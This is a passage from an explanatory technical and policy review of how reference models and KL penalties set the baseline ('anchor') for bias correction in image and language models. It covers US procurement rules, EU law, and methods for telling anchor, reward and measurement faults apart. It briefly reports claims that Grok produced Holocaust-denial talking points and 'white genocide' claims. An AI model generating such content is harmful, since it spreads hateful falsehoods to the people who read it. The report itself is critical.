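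The proof uses three replies, and an example with invented numbers shows how the limit causes harm. Ninety-nine per cent of people value reply C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The other 1% value B at 1, and A and C at 0. On average, C is worth 0.99, A about 0.10 and B 0.01. With s at 10, B wins about 1% of its comparisons with C, because the 1% who value B strongly prefer it, while A wins only 0.5%. If C appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as A or B, these results outweigh the rare direct comparisons between A and B, most of which A wins, and the reward model scores B above A.

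This mistake is harmless while the policy can choose C, which has the highest reward. But suppose the reference model almost never produces C and splits the rest of its probability evenly between A and B. A KL limit of 0.69 nats then keeps C rare but lets the policy move nearly all its probability to A or B. RLHF trains the policy to choose B, which is worth a tenth as much to people as A.

People lose far more from the limit than from that factor of ten. The best policy near this reference gives them an average value of about 0.10, when C would have given them 0.99. Distortion doesn't count this loss because it compares a method only with policies inside the limit. NLHF's guarantee has the same gap. It protects people from a bad choice among the replies the anchor allows, but if the anchor excludes what nearly everyone wants, no way of combining their preferences can make it available.

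The exponential result is a worst case that depends on annotators comparing replies very different from those the reference model writes. In ordinary RLHF, the initial model writes many of the compared replies itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions match. They know only that the distortion can still be about s when s is large, the same as without a limit. A developer can reduce the danger by collecting comparisons between replies that the reference model is likely to write.

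Average value is also only one way to combine preferences. In the three-reply example, it favors C for everyone, whereas preference matching would give B some probability because 1% of people love it. The developer, not the annotators, chooses between these rules and decides which annotators to hire.

### Users and their settings

Nizam and Davis let the person who writes the prompt choose the distribution. For a prompt such as "a doctor", the user can ask for equal shares of each group, shares that match a particular country or the whole world, or any other proportions. If the user wants real figures, GPT-4o looks them up and rates its confidence in them. It then writes a separate prompt for each group. The system uses each prompt to generate that group's share of the pictures, so the image model never has to process percentages.

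A user who expresses no preference still gets a target that someone else chose. In the experiments, the system defaulted to global statistics when GPT-4o could find them. If GPT-4o found none or its confidence was low, the system used equal shares of six skin types.

The researchers tested equal shares on 30 occupations. For high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon, 69% of the people one version of Stable Diffusion originally generated had the second-lightest of the six skin types, and under 2% had either of the two darkest. With equal shares as the target, those figures were 27% and 30%. Over all 30 occupations, the average error, measured by squared gaps from an even split between light, medium and dark skin, fell from 0.129 to 0.030.

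Two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, increased the same error to 0.378 and 0.335, respectively. EntiGen gave 93% of the people in low-status jobs dark skin. Nizam and Davis think this happened because captions seldom mention light skin, so the model responds strongly to words for dark skin and hardly at all to words for light skin. Their own system can also produce very uneven results if a user asks for them. When they set a target of 80% Black people for high-status jobs, 86% of the pictures showed the darkest skin type.

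The user chooses only the rule for dividing pictures among groups. A language model, GPT-4o, lists the groups for each prompt, so "equal shares" means equal shares of whichever groups it lists. Nizam and Davis ran no study with users, so it remains unclear whether people would understand or use the options. They acknowledge that somebody could use the system to leave a group out.

*Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets users set the mix of attributes in a group of generated pictures, even when the model ignores demographic instructions. The method samples a list of attributes from the user's target, then generates pictures until it has enough to fill the list. If a model draws chief executives as women 10% of the time and the user wants an even split, this takes five to six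 generated pictures for each one returned. Because the method only selects among outputs, the women in the final set look like the women the model already draws, and it cannot supply a kind of person the model never draws. The researchers take no position on which targets are better.

Letting users choose the anchor is easiest to defend when the pictures are for their own use. A teacher preparing a worksheet, for example, has a good reason to decide who appears on it. But much of the concern about image generators is about the combined effect of millions of pictures, most of which probably come from people who never change a setting. Giving users a choice therefore makes the default less binding but doesn't settle who should set it.

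### Governments as buyers and regulators

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which includes prioritizing "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The second requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to other buyers.

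The order cites Gemini's pictures of the pope and the Founding Fathers as an example of the problem, and its account of DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Manipulation implies a baseline that the outputs are moved away from, but the order doesn't specify one. If the baseline is the uncorrected model, raising the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images of "a doctor" from 7% to the 39% found among US doctors could count as manipulation. If the baseline is the workforce, the same change could count as a gain in accuracy.

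A vendor may also comply by disclosing its target. The second principle bars developers from intentionally building ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless a user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A target of equal shares would therefore be easier to defend if the vendor disclosed it, and easier still if the user had chosen it.

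In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued the required guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must obtain from a vendor an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for more, including system prompts, bias test results, and details of training that affects factual accuracy. Neither list includes a reference model or a target distribution, though a system prompt could reveal a target. For image generators, which prompted the order's best-known complaint, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable".

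OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

By late 2026, two of the government's main buyers had put the principles into contracts in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, published its contract clause in the autumn. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the clause, along with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause took effect on October 19, and according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a formal rulemaking will follow.

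The Pentagon kept closer to the order's wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract language to enforce the principles. Buyers can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

GSA's softer clause could still give the government considerable influence over the anchor. GSA reserves the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government decides on, and to suspend a model at any time. A vendor that adjusts its model until it passes such a test is training toward the test's standard. BSA, a software industry group, had asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". If the tests remain secret, the public can't examine the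 standard and vendors will have to guess at it.

Hickok makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the OMB guidance leaves too much to vendors. Vendors supply their own test results, the guidance requires no independent evaluation, and users' complaints can go to the vendor alone. Agencies have to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the major developers already had contracts. Hickok's main example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included Hickok's own organisation told OMB that Grok had produced Holocaust denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. If the government enforces a neutrality rule against only some models, vendors will learn more about the required anchor from the enforcement than from the text.

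Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. This is more specific than the US order because it identifies the population the data should resemble. A tool for screening applicants in Spain needs data that suit applicants in Spain, even if those data don't match the web or the world as a whole.

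Article 10 also requires developers to look for and take steps against biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The two duties can conflict. For example, hiring records may contain a country's past discrimination because they represent its past decisions very well. The Act leaves developers to work out how far to correct such records. These duties have not yet taken effect, and they would not apply to most general-purpose chatbots and image generators.

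A single model can also be subject to both US and European rules. OMB lets agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to comply with another government's regulations, so a vendor could be asked to explain a correction it made to comply with European rules. BSA asked GSA to remove a similar disclosure requirement from its clause.

An elected government has a better claim than an engineer to decide a contested public question. Its position can change after an election, while a model's training data and checkpoints carry earlier choices forward. A government that sets the standard for neutrality also has an interest in how models describe it.

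### Asking the public

Members of the public have helped write principles for chatbots, but they have rarely, if ever, set the proportions in a model's outputs. In the best-known case, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot's behavior. Anthropic trained a model on the rules that won broad support. It was about as capable as a model trained on rules the company had written, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions.

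The process selected statements that people in different opinion groups could accept. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it tends to leave out the questions developers most need answered. For example, nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should be impartial but disagree about whether an impartial picture of doctors shows 39% or 50% women.

Survey organisers could ask people for the number directly, but somebody would then have to decide how to combine the answers. If 60% of people want an even split and 40% want the workforce figure of 39%, the median answer is 50% and the average is 45.6%, which no respondent chose. The organisers would also have to decide whose answers to count. A company with users in many countries could survey its users, residents of its home country or the people its pictures depict, and might get a different target from each group.

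### Whether to take the figures at face value

Much of the disagreement about anchors would remain even if everyone accepted the same chooser and statistics. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace it to assumptions about what measurements mean. They distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as a college applicant's potential, from the evidence the decision-maker can see, such as test scores.

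One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the evidence closely reflects the underlying quality. A gap between groups' scores then reflects a real difference in that quality, and fairness means treating applicants with similar scores alike. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, so a gap in their scores must come from distortion between the quality and its measurement. Fairness then requires correcting for the gap.

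Methods that rest on one assumption go wrong if the other is true. A college that takes the scores at face value passes on any distortion in them, while a college that equalises the groups treats similar applicants differently if the scores are accurate. The college can't tell from the scores which assumption is true, because it never observes potential directly.

The argument needs some adapting here, because a picture of a doctor doesn't admit or reject anybody. The observed quantity is the share of US doctors who are women, and nobody seriously disputes that count. The underlying quantity is roughly what the share would be if schools, employers and families had treated everyone alike. People who think the workforce already reflects ability and free choice have a reason to anchor to labour statistics, while those who think it reflects unequal treatment have a reason to prefer a stated target,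 usually equal shares.

The two views agree more than the public argument suggests. Under both, a generator that draws women as 7% of doctors is wrong. Raising the share to 39% would fully meet the first view's target and go most of the way to the second's, which is 50%. The two targets are much further apart for occupations with a very uneven workforce.

More facts could narrow the dispute without ending it. A better labour survey would give a more exact figure for the present workforce, but neither side doubts the current one. Experiments that send employers identical applications under different names can show that discrimination occurs, but not what the workforce figure would be if it had never occurred, which need not be 50%. Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", on which groups may differ but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the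 causes of the differences were outside their members' control. No measurement could refute that reading, because it is a claim about what people owe one another.

Designers can also hold one view for some prompts and the other for the rest. Nizam and Davis let users anchor occupations to labour statistics. For "a person suspected of a crime", they refuse to use arrest records because the records partly reflect how police behave, and they use equal shares of skin types instead. That seems reasonable, but employers' behaviour affects labour statistics too. The system's designers decided which records to trust before users could choose anything.

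Some differences between groups do not reflect a hidden quality. Wang, Phan, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women. A model that treats the sexes alike on this question is wrong, whatever one thinks of the law. They argue that most fairness research has rewarded models for ignoring group differences, and they built a test of about 16,000 questions to measure whether models recognise differences when they should.

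The test separates descriptive questions, which facts can answer, from normative ones, which depend on values. The draft question is descriptive. Whether calling Muslims terrorists does more harm than calling girls terrorists is normative. Results for ten models showed that the ability it measures is distinct from what ordinary bias tests measure, and that some existing methods for reducing bias can weaken that ability. A penalty that pulls the model toward equal shares on every prompt could plausibly weaken it too, since it would reward the model for adding women to a picture of men registering for the draft.

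For descriptive prompts, then, the anchor comes from the facts, and both of Friedler and colleagues' views can accept it. For normative prompts, somebody has to state a target. It is often unclear which kind a short prompt is. Someone who types "a doctor" may want a typical member of today's profession, which is a descriptive request, or may want any doctor for a poster. Unless the user adds a few words to clarify, the model falls back on whatever anchor its developer chose.

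## Telling a wrong anchor from other faults

A fault in a corrected model has four possible causes: the anchor may contain the fault, the penalty may be too strong or too weak, the reward may favor the faulty outputs, or the measurement or code may contain a mistake. Each needs a different repair. A new reference model won't help if the reward is wrong, and retraining is wasted effort if the model was fine and a classifier miscounted its pictures.

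### A test from the closed-form optimum

Suppose every output either has the fault or doesn't, and let g be the reward for faulty outputs minus the reward for the others. Under the closed-form optimum,

ln(odds of the fault) = ln(odds of the fault under the anchor) + g/β

If a developer trains at several penalty strengths β and plots the log-odds of the fault against 1/β, the points should fall on a straight line. Its intercept is the anchor's own log-odds, and its slope is the reward gap. Raising β brings the model closer to the anchor, so a fault that remains or grows suggests that the anchor is the source. If the fault grows when β is lowered, the reward is the more likely source because it has more influence at low β.

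The table shows three invented models that should draw equal numbers of male and female chief executives. The first has an anchor with 90% men and the same reward for men and women. The second has an anchor with 98.8% men and a reward that is 0.22 higher for women. The third has an even anchor and a reward that is 0.22 higher for men.

| β | Men: anchor at fault, neutral reward | Men: anchor at fault, reward favors women | Men: reward at fault |
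|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 96% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 50% | 99% |

A developer who trained only at a β of 0.1 could not tell these models apart. Two runs at different values of β are enough to estimate both the anchor's odds and the reward gap. For the third model, the log-odds rise from 1.10 at a β of 0.2 to 2.20 at 0.1, while 1/β rises from 5 to 10. The slope, which estimates the reward gap, is 0.22. Extending the line to where 1/β is zero gives log-odds of zero, which means the anchor is even. A third run would show whether the points lie on a line.

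The second model's penalty could also be too strong, since lowering β to 0.05 gives an even split with the same anchor. But a lower β also weakens the penalty on all the model's other outputs, so choosing a better anchor may be safer.

To confirm the diagnosis, the developer can swap in an anchor known to be even while keeping β, the reward, the training data and the starting model fixed, so that only the anchor changes. The first model then draws 50% men. The second draws only 10%, because its reward still favors women and no longer has a skewed anchor to offset. The third stays at 90%. The model's log-odds should move by exactly the difference between the two anchors' log-odds. If they don't move at all when the anchors differ, the penalty probably isn't working.

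In practice, faulty outputs don't all earn the same reward. The slope at each β is then the difference in average reward between the faulty and non-faulty outputs the model produces at that β, so the line bends.

### Where the test can mislead

The formula assumes that training has converged. A model that starts as a copy of its anchor and trains too briefly will stay near it at every β, which can make a faulty reward look like a faulty anchor. If the share of faulty outputs is still changing when training stops, it is too early to apply the test.

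A bad anchor can also look like an optimisation failure. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers kept a reference policy's average action fixed and narrowed the spread of actions around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded, training became unstable and scores got worse. A developer who saw this might lower the learning rate, even though the cause was a reference that allowed almost no variation.

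The test assumes a fixed reference, so resetting the reference during training invalidates it. A heavy-tailed reward error can persist even at a high β, and a developer could mistake it for a fault in the anchor.

### One reference model, two results

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, varied β in this way on problems with several correct solutions. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a reward of one for any correct answer and zero otherwise. The reference was always the initial model, and β took six values from 0.001 to 0.3.

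Success is the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, and diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. In PantryPlan, the model chooses ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits. In MathIR, it chooses a sequence of algebraic steps that solves an equation. The "replay" rows show a method that doesn't use the penalty. It stores one example of each correct solution found during training and keeps training the model on all of them equally.

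| Task | Training | Success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | No penalty | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| PantryPlan | Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR | No penalty | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| MathIR | Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |

On PantryPlan, the initial model already had a diversity of 0.91, equivalent to about 11 equally common solutions per problem. The penalty preserved that variety, and the model still learned to answer correctly. On MathIR, the model trained with the same penalty usually failed and, when it succeeded, nearly always gave the same solution. The same small model learned the task with replay, so the pull toward its initial state probably caused the failure.

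d'Aliberti and colleagues conclude that an anchor can preserve only the diversity its reference already has. The initial model was a good reference for PantryPlan and a poor one for MathIR. They did not swap the reference, however, and a weaker penalty might have suited MathIR better, so the strength could also be at fault there.

The sweep also shows how the β test can wrongly implicate the reward. Averaged over three tasks, diversity fell as β fell, which would normally point to the reward. But the reward scored all correct solutions equally, so at the optimum their relative probabilities should match the initial model's at any β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that if the reference gives every output some probability, the optimum does too. A run that has completely lost a solution the reference could produce has therefore not reached the optimum.

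d'Aliberti and colleagues blame a feedback loop, in which training reinforces the solutions it samples most, and the model then samples them even more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly traces the collapse to maximising expected reward, with the KL penalty merely opposing it. Repeating the run with different random seeds could help to separate the two causes. A biased reward should favor the same outputs every time, while a feedback loop may settle on different ones.

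Repeated runs are necessary anyway, because results can vary widely with the random seed. On a Python task in the same study, two baseline runs that differed only in their seed ended with success rates of 0.172 and 1.000. Results also depend on when training stops. In one run without a penalty, a larger Qwen model's success rate on MathIR rose from 0.227 to 0.365 over the first 576 updates, then fell to zero by update 960 and stayed there.

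### Penalties that optimise something else

Training code has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let ρ be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the model's probability. Two common estimators are

K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

K1 and K3 both give the right KL divergence on average. If a model draws 50% men and its anchor has 90%, K1 is −0.59 for each man and 1.61 for each woman, while K3 is 0.21 and 0.81. Both average 0.51 nats. Engineers often prefer K3 because its values vary less.

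An estimator that is correct on average can still push the model in the wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares subtracting each estimate from the reward as a fixed number with adding it to the loss and differentiating it. Changing the model alters both the estimate for each token and how often the model produces that token, but differentiating the loss accounts only for the change in the estimate.

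With K1 in the loss, the penalty has zero effect on average. Its gradient averages changes in the model's log-probabilities over the model's own samples, and these changes cancel because probabilities sum to one. The penalty therefore adds noise without pulling the model toward the anchor.

| Estimator and position | What training follows | Result in language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended reverse KL | Stable |
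| K1 in the loss | Nothing, on average | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A badly biased version of the reverse KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | A forward KL at each token | Stable |

The popular GRPO method uses K3 in the loss. Developers who use it may believe they are applying a reverse KL when they are applying a forward one, which has a different optimum.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and compared the two stable versions, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss. With a β of 0.05, Qwen scored higher with K1 than with K3, by 6.2% in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in science. Some of the difference could come from the strength of the penalty, because the same β may not restrain a model equally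 under the two versions, and both versions did better when β was lower.

These results apply to models that train on their own fresh samples. When training used samples from older versions of the model, none of the four options gave an unbiased gradient, but the same two stayed stable.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusions about K1 and K3 in the loss, and also analyses K2, which is half the square of ln ρ. Unlike K1 and K3, K2 gives the correct reverse-KL gradient in the loss, but its value is wrong (0.73 nats in the example above, where the true figure is 0.51). You therefore can't tell from the KL figure in a training log whether the penalty is working properly.

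A more useful check is whether the model moves closer to its anchor as β rises. With K1 in the loss, it won't on average, and the share of faulty outputs will stay about the same at every β. A faulty anchor with a neutral reward produces a similar pattern, but with K1 the share may not match the anchor's own. With K3 in the loss, the model approaches the anchor at high β, so the general test still works, but the straight-line formula doesn't apply.

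### Comparing unlike prompts and captions

Measurement can create a fault where training did nothing wrong. Seshadri and colleagues asked whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender skews in its training data. They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, and compared them with training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. Their measure of amplification is

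|% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

A positive result means the generated images are further from an even split. The first comparison averaged 12.57 percentage points, which suggests the model has moved well away from its data.

But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. People are more likely to state a person's gender when it is unusual for the job. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated gender, compared with 30% for men. The full set of captions therefore included many women whose captions stated their gender, unlike a prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic". Some words also had different meanings in captions and prompts. "President" in a caption often meant the head of a company, but the model usually drew a head of state.

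| Comparison | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared when the captions resembled the prompts. The final figure of 0.68 overstates the improvement, because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. Even with the closest captions, amplification was 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" someone in the occupation, compared with 1.11 for "a photo of the face of" them.

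A developer who used all the captions as the anchor might have concluded that the penalty was too weak and raised β to correct a difference that came mostly from the comparison. But if people want more than 10% of engineers to be women, a model that faithfully reproduces 10% still has the wrong anchor. Prompt wording also matters. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so a developer should test several wordings and give the same ones to the model and its reference. An overall average can still hide errors on individual prompts.

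### Errors in the classifiers

Researchers usually use software to count the people in thousands of images. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to assign gender, partly because it had been more than 95% accurate on a set of real face photographs. Even a classifier that accurate makes a skewed model look closer to parity than it is if it mislabels women and men at the same rate. With a 5% error rate for each, a model that draws 10% women appears to draw 14%, because 9.5% of the pictures are correctly labelled women and 4.5% are mislabelled men. An even split would still measure as 50%.

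A classifier with unequal error rates can make a balanced model look biased. If it mislabels 10% of women and 2% of men, it will measure an even split as 46% women. Discarding uncertain cases can have a similar effect. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images with one detected face and a gender probability of at least 0.9. If such a rule discarded 30% of the women and 10% of the men from an evenly split set, 44% of the remaining people would be women.

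If the error rates are known, a developer can correct for them:

true share of women = (measured share − share of men mislabelled) / (1 − share of women mislabelled − share of men mislabelled)

People have to measure the rates by checking generated images, because a classifier may be less accurate on generated images than on photographs. Training against a classifier can also change the classifier's error rate, as Shen and colleagues found when their model produced faces that the classifier and human viewers labelled differently.

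Skin tone is harder because even people often disagree about it, as Garcia and colleagues' annotators did. Lighting also affects how dark a face looks, so a model that learns a brighter style could appear to draw lighter-skinned people without changing whom it depicts. Running the same classifier on the reference model's pictures reveals some of these errors, but not those caused by a change in style.

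### Models that cannot follow a stated distribution

Some developers ask a language model to sample from a target distribution itself, for example when it writes prompts for an image generator. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested this with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 15 standard probability distributions. When asked for 1,000 numbers in a single reply, the median model passed a statistical test for 7% of the distributions. When asked for one number in each of 1,000 separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed for none.

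Many of the errors were large, although a test with 1,000 samples can also fail a model for a modest one. Six models each wrote 1,000 image prompts about a person in a coat. The targets for gender and race came from US census figures, and seven coat colours were to appear equally often. GPT-4o made 75% of the people male, against a target of 49.5%, and none Hispanic, against a target of 20%. Llama 4 Scout made 97% of the people female. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, which suggests that social stereotypes are only part of the problem.

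In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it always answered A. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B. So the model used the instruction, but only to pick the most likely answer. Across five target distributions, the average total variation distance from the target was at least 0.43 when GPT-4o sampled and only 0.03 when it described them. Describing the distribution is an easy test, since the prompt gives the percentages.

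Training models to follow instructions seems to worsen the problem. Jang and colleagues measured OLMo 2, an open model, after each stage of training. Its average distance from the targets was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore see a model move away from a target even though the target is correct.

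Sampling differently from the model helps only a little, because the model's probabilities are wrong. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen2.5 model to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. On types of distribution outside the training set, the best method without training removed 19% of the error, even with a sampling temperature tuned separately for each target.

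Training can do better, if the reward tells the model which outputs to change. Because GRPO judges each output against its group's average, the model learns nothing if every output receives the same score for how well the group matches the target. Arabi and colleagues instead give each output its own reward:

2 × (target share of that outcome − its share among the other outputs in the group)

Suppose the target is 50% women and a group of 64 pictures shows 48 men and 16 women. Each picture of a man gets −0.49 and each picture of a woman gets +0.52, so training shifts the model toward generating more women. In experiments, this method removed 79% of the error on most of the training distributions and 36% on the unfamiliar types.

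A developer can check for this problem without retraining by using ordinary code to choose an attribute at random for each request, then instructing the model to use it. If the outputs then match the target, the earlier miss came from the model's sampling. If they still miss it, either the model isn't following the individual instructions or the measurement is wrong.
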